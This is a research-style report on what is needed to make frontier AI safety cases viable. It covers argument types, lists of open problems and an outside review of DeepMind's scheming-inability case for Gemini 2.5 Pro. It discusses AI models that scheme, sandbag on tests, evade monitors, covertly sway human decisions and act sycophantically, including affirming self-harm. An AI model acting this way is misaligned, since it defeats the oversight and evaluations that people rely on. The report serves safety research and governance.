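# Research needed to make frontier AI safety cases viable

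## What a safety case is and what would make one credible

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. Nuclear operators and railways have written safety cases for decades, usually before a major decision such as whether to start up a plant. The developer or operator writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator makes the decision. Researchers, governments and some AI companies now want safety cases for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far.

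In a safety case, a company has to argue that the remaining risk from its system is acceptable, and reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Much safety paperwork instead records which design rules a company followed and which tests it ran, but a company can do all of that and still have an unsafe product.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, still uses licences under the Nuclear Installations Act of that year, and the licence conditions require operators to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in the older method of complying with prescribed design rules, and safety cases spread to petrochemicals, rail, defence, aviation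 and cars. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) found little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

### The four parts of a case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objective, argument and evidence, and sketch one for a hypothetical but fairly ordinary frontier model.

The scope is the system, uses, users, safeguards and period that the case covers. In the sketch, the developer trained a trillion-parameter network on web text, using 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and then tuned it on human feedback to be helpful and harmless. Anyone with a free online account can use it. A second AI system monitors activity and flags suspected breaches of the usage policy to a member of staff. The case allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and better scaffolding (software around a model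 that, for instance, lets it use tools), plus a margin for further training. The developer has to write a new case once the model's capabilities exceed that allowance.

The objective defines "safe enough". In the sketch, the yearly probability that the model causes an event killing at least 1,000 people must stay below 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. To show this from operating experience alone, with 95% confidence, a developer would need roughly thirty million years of use without such an event. The developer therefore has to argue from other facts. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that, if all true, imply that the model meets the objective. Here the main claim is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer breaks this down into a set of capability "red lines" and claims that the model crosses none of them.

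The evidence supports the claims at the bottom of the hierarchy. In the sketch, it includes a report on how the developer identified risks, the results of consulting experts on where to set the red lines, an evaluation report with the test script, a report from outside testers who attacked the model, and a forecast of how much the model's abilities might grow with later enhancements.

Nothing on that list measures a probability anywhere near one in ten million. At present, the step from "the model is below the red lines" to "the risk is below 10⁻⁷" relies on expert judgement. Buhl, Sett and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration, and do not claim that such a case would be sound even for near-term systems.

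People easily confuse a safety case with two other documents that AI companies already publish. One is the safety framework, a company-wide policy in which a developer names the dangers it will test for and sets capability thresholds, levels of ability above which it says further safeguards are needed. Unlike a safety case, which covers one system, a framework applies to every model the company builds. A safety case must also do more than show that a model complies with the framework. The developer must justify the framework itself and explain why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to release in the way it plans to.

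The other is a report of test results, such as the system card that usually accompanies a new model. Readers learn how the model scored but have to work out for themselves what would follow if a score were wrong. Some company documents now go further. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* (2026) whose section on misalignment (the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend) organizes eight numbered claims around a core argument. One claim is that the company's own threat modelling is sufficient. A critic can dispute that claim directly, which is hard to do with a table of scores.

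### Four families of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four families, and most later work on frontier AI uses its names for them.

In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards around the model prevent the harm. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer concedes that the model could cause the harm but argues that it reliably won't. The evidence would be good behaviour across a wide range of tests and reasons to expect the same behaviour after release. In a deference argument, humans first establish that AI advisers are at least as credible as human decision-makers, then rely on the advisers' judgement that another system is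 safe. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly this order as models grow more powerful.

Inability arguments came first because most of the evidence for them already existed, as developers were testing their models for dangerous skills before anyone asked them for safety cases. *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes inability as the implicit argument whenever someone uses such tests to show that a system is safe.

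In Clymer and colleagues' version of the argument, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) lists the ways the model or its users could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model unable to do them could not carry out the real attack either. The developer trains the model specifically on those tasks, and the model still fails. This result shows that the model is safe only if three conditions hold. The extra training must be good enough to have brought out the ability if it was there, the model must not acquire the ability later during the release period, and the red team must be about as inventive as the people and systems it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues single out the last condition as hard to justify, since no red team will think of everything.

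If a weak model fails the easiest hacking exercises, a few errors in the choice of exercises will not change the conclusion. As scores approach the threshold, it matters much more whether the exercises represent the real ability, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). The AI Security Institute concludes that confidence in an inability argument should fall as results near the threshold.

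Some models have already passed that point in particular domains. In its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025), OpenAI said it would treat the new agent as having "High" biological and chemical capability, and it activated the corresponding safeguards. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons and argues inability only for novel ones.

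Anthropic argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers, and so posed very little risk from automated research. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests, meaning it scored too high for them to reveal the limits of its ability. METR also reported that Anthropic's determination rested primarily on a survey of 16 staff. The claim may well have been true, but such a small survey is weak support for it.

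Control arguments should last longer, but they also depend on a limit to the model's capabilities. A developer who relies on safeguards has to show that neither the model nor its users can get around them, usually by having a red team try. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains that this gets harder to defend once a model is about as capable as human experts, because nobody can then be confident that the red team's attacks are at least as good as the model's own. For sufficiently advanced systems, the remaining options are to argue that the model is trustworthy or to defer to advisers, who must themselves be trustworthy. These arguments have the least support. Clymer and colleagues think the two main ways of supporting a trustworthiness argument for advanced systems will likely need fundamental research advances.

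The later cases still rely partly on inability, though. For example, a developer who relies on safeguards against criminal users still has to argue that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm on its own initiative.

### What "viable" means

No agreed standard fixes when a frontier AI safety case is good enough to rely on. A viable case, at a minimum, meets four conditions:

1. The claim is precise. It names the harm, the system and the circumstances closely enough that people can agree on what would make it false.
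2. The steps are valid. If the sub-claims are true, the claim above them follows.
3. The evidence bears on the real use, meaning the model that people will actually have, with its actual safeguards and users.
4. A reviewer who did not write the case can reject it.

When checking the steps and evidence in a safety case, safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a specific doubt that, if it holds, breaks or weakens a step of the argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) gives the example of a doubt about the evidence that monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within a day. The developer must refute the doubt, mitigate it or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

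Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) is a notation that shows which argument links each claim to its sub-claims and evidence. A CAE diagram is usually a tree. The top-level claim, which the whole case is meant to establish, is at the top, and the evidence is at the bottom.

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and challenging safety cases until no credible doubt could change the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) ask that sub-claims guarantee the claim above them wherever possible, and that developers acknowledge and examine any step where the sub-claims only suggest it.

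Evidence that looks strong can be worth nothing if it comes from an earlier version of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine engineers who defend their method of judging test results by pointing out that they validated it extensively on the previous version. The requirements have changed slightly since then, so the old validation cannot show whether the method judges results correctly against the new ones. Without further information, Bloomfield and Rushby give it no weight. Frontier developers change their models often, so they will face this problem repeatedly.

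*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) describes a process in which a red team either returns the case with objections or passes it to the decision-maker, who can also reject it. The case can realistically be rejected only if the reviewer has enough access to check the evidence and the company is willing to delay a release.

A safety case can be fully signed off and still meet hardly any of these conditions. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes what the inquiry led by Haddon-Cave found about the aircraft's safety case. The manufacturers had written it under contract, without involving the engineers and crews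 at the aircraft's home base. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been closed off or properly mitigated. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". He still thought safety cases invaluable, but wanted the armed forces to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming that a system was safe.

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering, worry that frontier AI is heading the same way. As they read it, the AI literature mostly treats a model as safe to deploy because the developer tested it at the end and found no problem. Aerospace engineers would not accept that, because an aircraft's safety depends on decisions made throughout its design, and testing is only one step. The criticism is fair to much of the early work, but less so to Buhl, Sett and colleagues, who recommend that developers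 start the case during development and keep it up to date after release. The criticism also means the evidence has to cover training, since choices made then affect how the released model behaves. OpenAI now describes safety cases for training runs as an "aspirational north star".

Writing a safety case can be worthwhile even when the result is far from viable. An explicit argument gives people something definite to disagree about, and the AI Security Institute reports that drafting its inability template revealed several such disagreements. Researchers write safety case sketches, draft arguments they don't claim are complete, to find out which claims lack support. *Safety cases at AISI* announced a programme of sketches for models more advanced than any that then existed, and the institute's researchers have said that nobody can yet write a full and correct case for a frontier system. A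 sketch that exposes a claim nobody can support is useful because it shows the developer where to direct its research, but it gives the developer no more reason to think the model is safe.

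## What the published lists of open problems name

Six publications from 2024 to 2026 describe problems that researchers still have to solve before anyone can write a sound safety case for a frontier model. Three are about safety cases, and the other three cover the risks of advanced AI in general and mention safety cases only briefly. All six express doubt that current tests are good enough. They differ on much of the rest, and none ranks the gaps by importance or estimates when research might close them.

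### Lists written about safety cases

The earliest list is the research agenda in which Geoffrey Irving announced the AI Security Institute's programme of safety case sketches in 2024. It deals mainly with the risk that people lose control of much more capable models. Irving wanted AI companies, academics and civil society groups to inspect the sketches and build on them, and he warned of three obstacles. First, every known way of measuring or reducing the risk depends on open scientific or engineering questions, so anyone who writes a case now has to assume the results of experiments that nobody has run. Second, a case needs negative evidence, such as a red team's failure to break the safeguards, along with grounds for thinking the team was skilled enough and had good reason to try hard. Third, researchers disagree strongly about how likely severe harm is and which safety methods work.

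Irving gives five examples of these disagreements. The first is whether sufficiently capable models will try to subvert the measures meant to control them. The second is whether people, with help from other AI models, can still supervise a model that is better than they are at the task. The third is whether mathematical proofs of safety can work for systems this large, and the fourth is how much formal structure a safety case should have. The fifth was whether AI performance might level off before severe risks became possible, which would have made this work unnecessary.

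Events have largely settled the fifth question. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international conference, multiple developers now report that their tests no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse. But the agenda describes current capabilities as insufficient for loss of control, the danger Irving mainly had in mind.

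Buhl, Sett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, wrote for companies and regulators. They name two technical challenges, which are agreeing on a method, including how good a case must be to pass, and inventing safeguards that would hold for much more capable models. They also name three institutional challenges that Irving's agenda does not include: setting up a proper review process, finding reviewers with enough expertise and time, and bringing in outside organisations.

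Choosing who should review safety cases involves trade-offs. An ethics board is more independent than a company's own safety team, but its members probably have less time and less hands-on experience with the models. A government regulator needs secure storage for the cases, which will contain trade secrets, and may have to pay above its usual salaries to attract people from the industry.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues want companies to start writing safety cases now, despite these open problems, because practice will improve the method. But until the method is more robust, they don't want decision-makers to rely on the results. They also don't think companies should wait until safeguards for advanced models exist before writing cases. If nobody can write an adequate case for a dangerous system, they say the developer should not deploy it, which is a demanding position because an unsolved research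 problem could then keep a product off the market.

The third list comes from Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*. They work at the AI Security Institute and cover open questions about both method and implementation. In the institute's summary of the paper, which is written for developers who already have safety frameworks, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues give four examples of what nobody yet knows:

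- how to specify the top-level claim
- which notation works best for frontier AI
- how to quantify confidence in an argument
- how far arguments and evaluations generalise.

The choice of notation is probably the least serious of the four problems. A developer could use either Claims, Arguments, Evidence or its well-known alternative, Goal Structuring Notation. Irving had already remarked that, whatever the structure, most of the crucial details will rest on scientific debate about experiments. Confidence is a harder problem. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied an established method to a single argument, about misuse for cyber attacks, and still found it difficult to put a number on confidence in the conclusion.

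Generalisation looks like the most damaging open problem. Developers test a particular version of a model on a limited set of tasks, then claim something about millions of uses over months. If they can't say how far a test result carries over, they can't support that claim or reuse the argument for the next model.

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues mention three more questions, about machine learning itself, that keep coming up when researchers sketch safety cases: how reliable capability tests are, whether testers are getting the model to show the most it can do (elicitation), and whether future models could deliberately underperform on the tests (sandbagging).

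### From a sketch to a research question

These questions recur because of how the institute works. A researcher picks a safety method and writes out the argument for it in detail, guessing where necessary. The researcher then looks for the unsupported claim and turns it into a question someone can investigate.

Irving thinks a detailed sketch of part of a safety case is more useful than an outline of the whole, because the holes are easier to see. Suppose a developer uses safeguards to contain a model and has a red team attack them. In a detailed sketch, the writer has to say where the model will run, which safeguards surround it, and whether the red team may keep trying new jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training) until one works. A critic can object to any of those choices, but would find little to object to if the writer said only that a red team had tested the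 safeguards.

The inability argument, for example, holds only if the extra training on proxy tasks was good enough to bring out any hidden ability. Ordinary experience with training offers some support for that claim when a model is trying its best, but there is much less evidence for it when a model underperforms on purpose. Researchers therefore need to find out whether training can reliably bring out an ability that a model is hiding, and a laboratory can study that without finishing the rest of the safety case.

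The institute's alignment team treats whole research programmes this way. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is built around a training method in which AI models argue against each other. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes splitting such a case into sub-problems that many people can work on in parallel. Even Feakins and colleagues, who are critics of the field, found existing sketches useful for their own case study.

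Sketching a safety case reveals gaps that show up as unsupported claims, but it misses several other kinds. The most worrying is a harm that nobody thought of, because a sketch starts from a named danger. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to catch that its GPT-4o model had become excessively sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. The model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. A safety case about weapons and hacking could have had good evidence for every claim and still missed this problem.

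Sketches also can't show much about institutions. Nobody has to approve a sketch before a product launch, so writing one won't reveal whether reviewers are short of time or whether the company ignores them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues based their warnings about review largely on the experience of other industries.

Working on one part at a time can also hide conflicts between parts. Two sketches may each look sound while relying on assumptions that can't both be true. For instance, one may depend on human staff checking every alert, while the other involves more alerts than staff can read. The Singapore agenda asks for an assessment of how the components interact with each other and the outside world, which no partial sketch can supply.

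Writing a sketch years ahead means guessing details of the system, so any gap it uncovers may be in a system that nobody ends up building. Irving accepts that these guesses make sketches less widely applicable, and wants to combine sketches with templates, which are rougher arguments that developers can fill in for their own systems.

Finally, anyone who sketches a safety case assumes it is the right tool. The group that listed this assumption as an open problem did not start by sketching a safety case.

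### Three types of open problem

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, started from the international standards that companies in many industries use to manage risk. The 29 authors, led from the University of Oxford, went through the standard stages (planning, identifying, analysing, evaluating and mitigating risk), reviewed the literature on each and asked what frontier AI makes difficult. They came up with 39 open problems, named who should work on each, and sorted them into three types:

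- **Lack of consensus.** Scientists or engineers don't agree on the answer. Eight problems are of this type.
- **Conflict with established risk management.** The usual methods fit frontier AI badly, or AI developers' practices depart from them. There are 19 of these.
- **Poor implementation.** People broadly agree on what to do, but companies or governments don't do it, or do it badly. There are 12.

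Only one of the 39 problems is explicitly about safety cases, though many of the others concern claims that a safety case would have to support. Sorting the problems by type is useful because each type calls for a different remedy. Judging by the number of each type, more laboratory research would not address most of them. However, a search that starts from risk management standards will tend to find many places where AI doesn't fit them, so the count of 19 may partly reflect that starting point.

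Researchers need to agree on how to design capability tests that stay valid and reproducible as models improve. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter a model's score. Testers may also underestimate a model by giving it weaker tools or less computing power than its later users will have. Researchers can study these effects and might come to agree on how to allow for them.

The second type includes the question of whether a safety case is the right way to justify deployment at all. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies, and the cases are less useful when risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a safety case can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety, especially about unpredictable failures with severe effects. Better tests would help only a little, because someone still has to decide which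 risks a safety case can cover and what to do about the others.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from similar facts. Frontier AI is new, poorly understood and fast-changing, so a regulator's detailed rules will probably be bad and hard to change. They think it's better to require developers, who know most about their own systems, to argue that those systems are safe. This is a good argument for preferring safety cases to fixed rules, but it doesn't answer Ziosi and colleagues' objection, because developers who don't know what the hazards are can't argue about them under either arrangement.

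Safety margins are an example of poor implementation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to leave a margin below their risk limits in case, for example, tests failed to bring out a model's full ability. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave no such margin. Choosing the right size is difficult, but companies could start using margins without a scientific breakthrough.

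Some of the other labels make problems look easier than they are. Ziosi and colleagues classify developers' inconsistent application of their criteria for acceptable risk as an implementation problem. Under conflict with established methods, they list a problem that comes first, which is how to tie those criteria to actual harm. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These describe what a model can do but not how likely anyone is to get hurt, so developers could all apply the same thresholds consistently and still not know the risk.

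Another difficulty is that the many developers who ask how much risk a model adds use different baselines: human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own last model or a competitor's. A company that always compares with its last model could approve every release while the total risk keeps rising. Anyone who wants to specify a top-level claim, the first of the AI Security Institute's four unknowns, has to choose a baseline before doing so.

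### Where the lists agree

Two of the broader publications come from international efforts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) summarises for policymakers the evidence published before December 2025 and points out where evidence is missing. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain asked for the series, and 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser. One finding that bears directly on safety cases is that testing before release has become harder, because models more often tell a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

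The Singapore agenda is meant as a companion that sets research priorities. Its first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), divided the field into developing trustworthy systems, assessing risk and controlling systems after release. The second edition (2026) adds a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba.

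The list has only a short passage on safety cases, about the need to combine evidence from a system's whole life cycle and all its safeguards. It covers tests at much greater length, and concludes that current ones can't rule out a given harmful capability. The worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower limit on how badly the model could behave.

The table compares the five publications that list open problems. A dash means the publication doesn't list that item as an open problem. The third column is based on the AI Security Institute's summary of the 2025 paper.

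| Problem | AI Security Institute (2024) | Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) | Buhl, Hilton and colleagues (2025) | Ziosi and colleagues (2026) | Singapore Consensus (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far to trust tests and red teams | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What counts as safe enough | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How to make more capable models safe | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| How to get competent, independent review | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
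| Which structure or notation to use | Yes | – | Yes | – | – |
| How to put a number on confidence in the argument | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Whether AI performance will level off | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Whether a safety case is the right tool | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Ranking of the gaps by importance | – | – | – | – | – |
| Date by which research might close them | – | – | – | – | – |

The groups that wrote the five lists overlap, so the agreement in the top row counts for less than it would if the groups were separate. Irving worked on both of the institute's lists, and Buhl worked on two of the first three. At least five of the Oxford paper's authors also contributed to the 2026 Singapore agenda, including Stephen Casper, one of the agenda's lead writers. Bengio chairs the international report and sits on the Singapore steering committee. The weakness of tests does have independent support,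 because developers have said that their own tests can't rule out dangerous capabilities, even though they have an incentive to report good news.

The lack of a ranking is partly deliberate. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a topic with few listed problems isn't necessarily well developed or unimportant, because it may be one that nobody understands well enough to describe. Buhl, Sett and colleagues come closest to a ranking by saying which problems should delay the use of safety cases, but they don't say which to fund first. Clymer and colleagues ranked the arguments that a developer might use. They scored them on how soon a developer could make them, how much confidence they could give and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. Monitoring was among the three that scored best, and none got full marks on all three criteria. A funder could learn from these scores which arguments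 developers could make soon, but not which missing evidence is delaying the most safety cases.

The Singapore agenda, written in July 2026, says the most about timing. It states that better tests of dangerous capabilities "may be critical on the timescale of several months". This is a judgement about how soon developers will need the tests, and it includes no estimate of how long researchers will take to produce them.

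## What outside reviewers found in a published safety case

The published lists describe gaps in general terms. A safety case published by Google DeepMind shows where some of those gaps appear in practice, and it is explicit enough for outsiders to check step by step. The case is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which DeepMind released that year, could not cause severe harm by scheming while the company used it internally. A team of outsiders then tried to find flaws in the argument, as Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

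### DeepMind's argument

As Barrett and colleagues restate it, the argument has three premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs top human-level stealth. It must be able to hide its actions from overseers about as well as the most skilled people could.
2. It also needs at least basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows enough about what it is and where it is running to make use of those facts.
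3. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If all three premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm, whatever its aims. DeepMind therefore doesn't have to prove that the model's aims are good, which would be much harder.

The premise about stealth comes from a comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues reason that ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company. If DeepMind watches its models as closely as its staff, a model would have to be as good at hiding as those people. The paper supports the premise about awareness by citing what it calls expert consensus.

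The claim that Gemini lacks one of the abilities rests on five stealth tests and eleven awareness tests. The stealth tests covered tasks such as concealing an action, avoiding detection by a monitor and influencing a person's decision. In the awareness tests, testers checked whether Gemini, working as an agent on a computer, would notice and use facts about its own setup. DeepMind reported that Gemini did worse than people on the stealth tests and failed the awareness tests. It also warned that the human scores should be taken "with a pinch of salt" and called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

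DeepMind's inability argument is partly a control argument, because a model needs great stealth only if someone competent is watching. If oversight gets worse, a less stealthy model could do the same damage, and DeepMind's test scores would no longer show that Gemini is safe. The reviewers noticed this on first reading and listed it among the points they would have developed with more time.

### Scope, hazards and logic

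Six reviewers used Assurance 2.0 to assess the case, each working about a day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, co-invented Assurance 2.0, so the paper's praise for the method isn't independent. Readers can still check each objection against DeepMind's text.

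The DeepMind paper doesn't define "severe harm". Elsewhere, DeepMind researchers have described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold for society to decide. Barrett and colleagues respond that society hasn't decided, so the developer has to say which harms its case covers. For their review, they drew on a New York law and British security guidance, and counted a single incident as severe if it cost more than $1 billion, killed more than 100 people or caused thousands of casualties.

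The paper also does not specify whether "the model" means the trained network alone or the network plus the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The reviewers diagrammed a realistic deployment with eleven components, including the language model, the staff who assign and approve work, the access controls, the monitors and the logs. By their account, DeepMind had tested only the language model. The other ten components can change the result, since a model that fails an awareness test may have plenty of information about its situation once staff give it documents, a memory and access to internal tools.

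"Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. The reviewers needed to know which, because how much evidence they should demand depends on how much damage the model could do. They judged that the case needed to meet a very high standard of proof with either meaning.

DeepMind expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable sign that it had expired. The company is also working to improve some of the abilities that would invalidate the case. Planning and understanding what people are thinking make a model more useful, but would also make it better at deceiving them. Barrett and colleagues want the developer to say in advance what behaviour would invalidate the case.

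DeepMind's hazard analysis described how a scheming model might do harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. The reviewers thought this was a useful start but found no hazard log (a record of each danger with its causes, consequences and severity), no target for acceptable risk and no estimate of the remaining risk. DeepMind may have these but not have published them. Without a published risk target, outsiders can't tell how much test evidence would be enough.

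The review also found faults in the logic. The headline claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but the text covers only harm through scheming. In several places, the diagram links evidence directly to a claim without explaining why the evidence supports it.

The reviewers list 20 defeaters. DeepMind had already published ten of them, including that models can act faster than people and that commercial pressure might weaken oversight. It concluded that the case would hold for the near future despite these ten doubts, but it didn't estimate the risk they leave or say why that risk is acceptable.

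One of the reviewers' logical objections is less convincing. The third premise says that the model lacks at least one of the two abilities, and the reviewers want DeepMind to show that it lacks both. But if severe harm requires both abilities, ruling out either is enough. The reviewers' examples, such as a stealthy but unaware model that gets the information it needs from its instructions, are objections to the claim that harm requires both. Showing that the model lacks both would still be useful, because the conclusion would then hold even if only one ability were needed for harm, and DeepMind had already tested for both.

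### Whether accidents can refute a claim about schemers

The premise about stealth depends on the claim that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph making the comparison with employees. They looked for counter-examples and proposed two.

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In both cases, people who weren't hiding anything made a bad change to an important system, and the ordinary checks didn't stop it.

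The CrowdStrike outage contradicts DeepMind's claim, taken literally, because people under ordinary oversight caused severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker example because its loss was less than half of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold.

However, DeepMind was reasoning about deliberate sabotage, and the CrowdStrike accident can't show that a saboteur would have succeeded. A saboteur would also have to get past companies' defences against malice, such as vetting new staff and investigating suspicious behaviour, which do little to prevent honest mistakes.

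Accidents are still some evidence of how easily a saboteur could succeed. If colleagues approve a disastrous change that nobody has disguised, a saboteur might not need much skill to get a similar one approved. Such accidents are rare partly because nobody is trying to cause them, whereas a saboteur would be trying. The threat of dismissal or prison also deters many people but may not deter a model.

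The reviewers' appendix briefly mentions Société Générale, the French bank that announced in 2008 that it had lost about €4.9 billion after a relatively junior trader deliberately concealed unauthorised bets. Because the trader was under professional oversight, this example bears directly on DeepMind's reasoning and deserved more space than either accident.

The accidents count against the headline claim, which covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. Barrett and colleagues understood DeepMind to have made the claim broad on purpose, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. DeepMind could narrow the claim to deliberate sabotage, but it would then need evidence about sabotage specifically. It could, for instance, plant harmful changes among those its staff review and count how many they catch.

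The premise about awareness also has little support. The reviewers found that the sources DeepMind cited treat situational awareness as a matter of degree and as relevant to safety. None of them establishes "basic" awareness as the minimum for severe harm. One of the cited papers also discusses ways training can go wrong even if the model has no situational awareness.

### How far the tests support the conclusion

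To weigh the tests, the reviewers asked of each claim whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. A failed test is weak evidence that an ability is missing if the model would probably have failed anyway for some other reason. They graded the support in words:

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
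| Gemini did worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| Gemini fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| Gemini lacks sufficient awareness | Weak |

The two claims about what Gemini can do in real use have the weakest support, and the argument depends on them.

Nine of the eleven awareness tests follow one pattern, in which the model has to realise that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. A model that has the awareness being tested might still fail because it gives up easily or handles tools badly. The tests mostly ran in a single session, so they couldn't detect awareness that builds up over many sessions.

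Two of the five stealth tests provide most of the support for DeepMind's claim. A third involved long-term strategy, so a poor score may only mean that the model plans badly. The other two measure persuasion or weak oversight as much as stealth, and the reviewers counted them as slight evidence against the claim.

The two reviewers who did this grading said it forced them to look at the evidence from different angles, but they found the results "not directly useful". They published no numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped.

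### The counter-cases and the verdict

The reviewers then wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that DeepMind hasn't justified its conclusion. They didn't try to show in any of them that Gemini will cause severe harm.

One problem the reviewers found is that the safety case relies on tests. DeepMind acknowledged that its model might be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming) but took no steps to rule this out. This is a bigger problem than usual because a model with the awareness DeepMind was testing for would have both the means and a motive to hide that awareness. The reviewers add that no known method can show, from a system's behaviour alone, that it meets the one-in-a-billion failure rates expected in fields such as aviation.

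Another counter-case concerns human oversight and draws on DeepMind's own results. In one of the stealth tests, current models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection, which is a problem for an argument that relies on people to notice when something is wrong. The reviewers also point out that models can produce more work than anyone can check, and that many copies of one model may all share the same flaw.

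The last counter-case is that product testing alone cannot justify deployment. The developer also has to control changes between versions, protect the testing software from the model under test, and give someone the authority to stop a release. These are reasonable requirements for a company but not for a research paper.

It is unclear whether DeepMind meant the document to support a real deployment decision or only as research. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but DeepMind's later safety framework calls the company's approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers judged it by the standards of a real deployment decision. If it was only research, the missing hazard log is not a serious fault, but the weak support for the conclusion would be a problem in either case.

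Barrett and colleagues conclude that the case has important gaps, which they attribute more to the state of the field than to DeepMind. They also call the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. They could find so many faults partly because DeepMind had laid out its reasoning.

### What reviewers need from a developer

The review took about four person-months for a single round of comments. The team identified many of the main concerns as soon as they pooled their notes from a first reading. Much of the later effort went into reconstructing what DeepMind hadn't supplied, such as the system diagram and the hazard analysis. The reviewers say that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents.

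The reviewers want developers to state which decision the case supports, exactly which version of the system it covers and what conditions would invalidate the case. They also want the hazard log and the full test designs. For claims about oversight, they need logs, examples of near misses and evidence that the controls were running. Ideally, reviewers would also run their own tests. They accept that developers may have to keep some of this material secret, provided the developers say publicly that it exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted outsiders where possible.

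### METR's access to Anthropic

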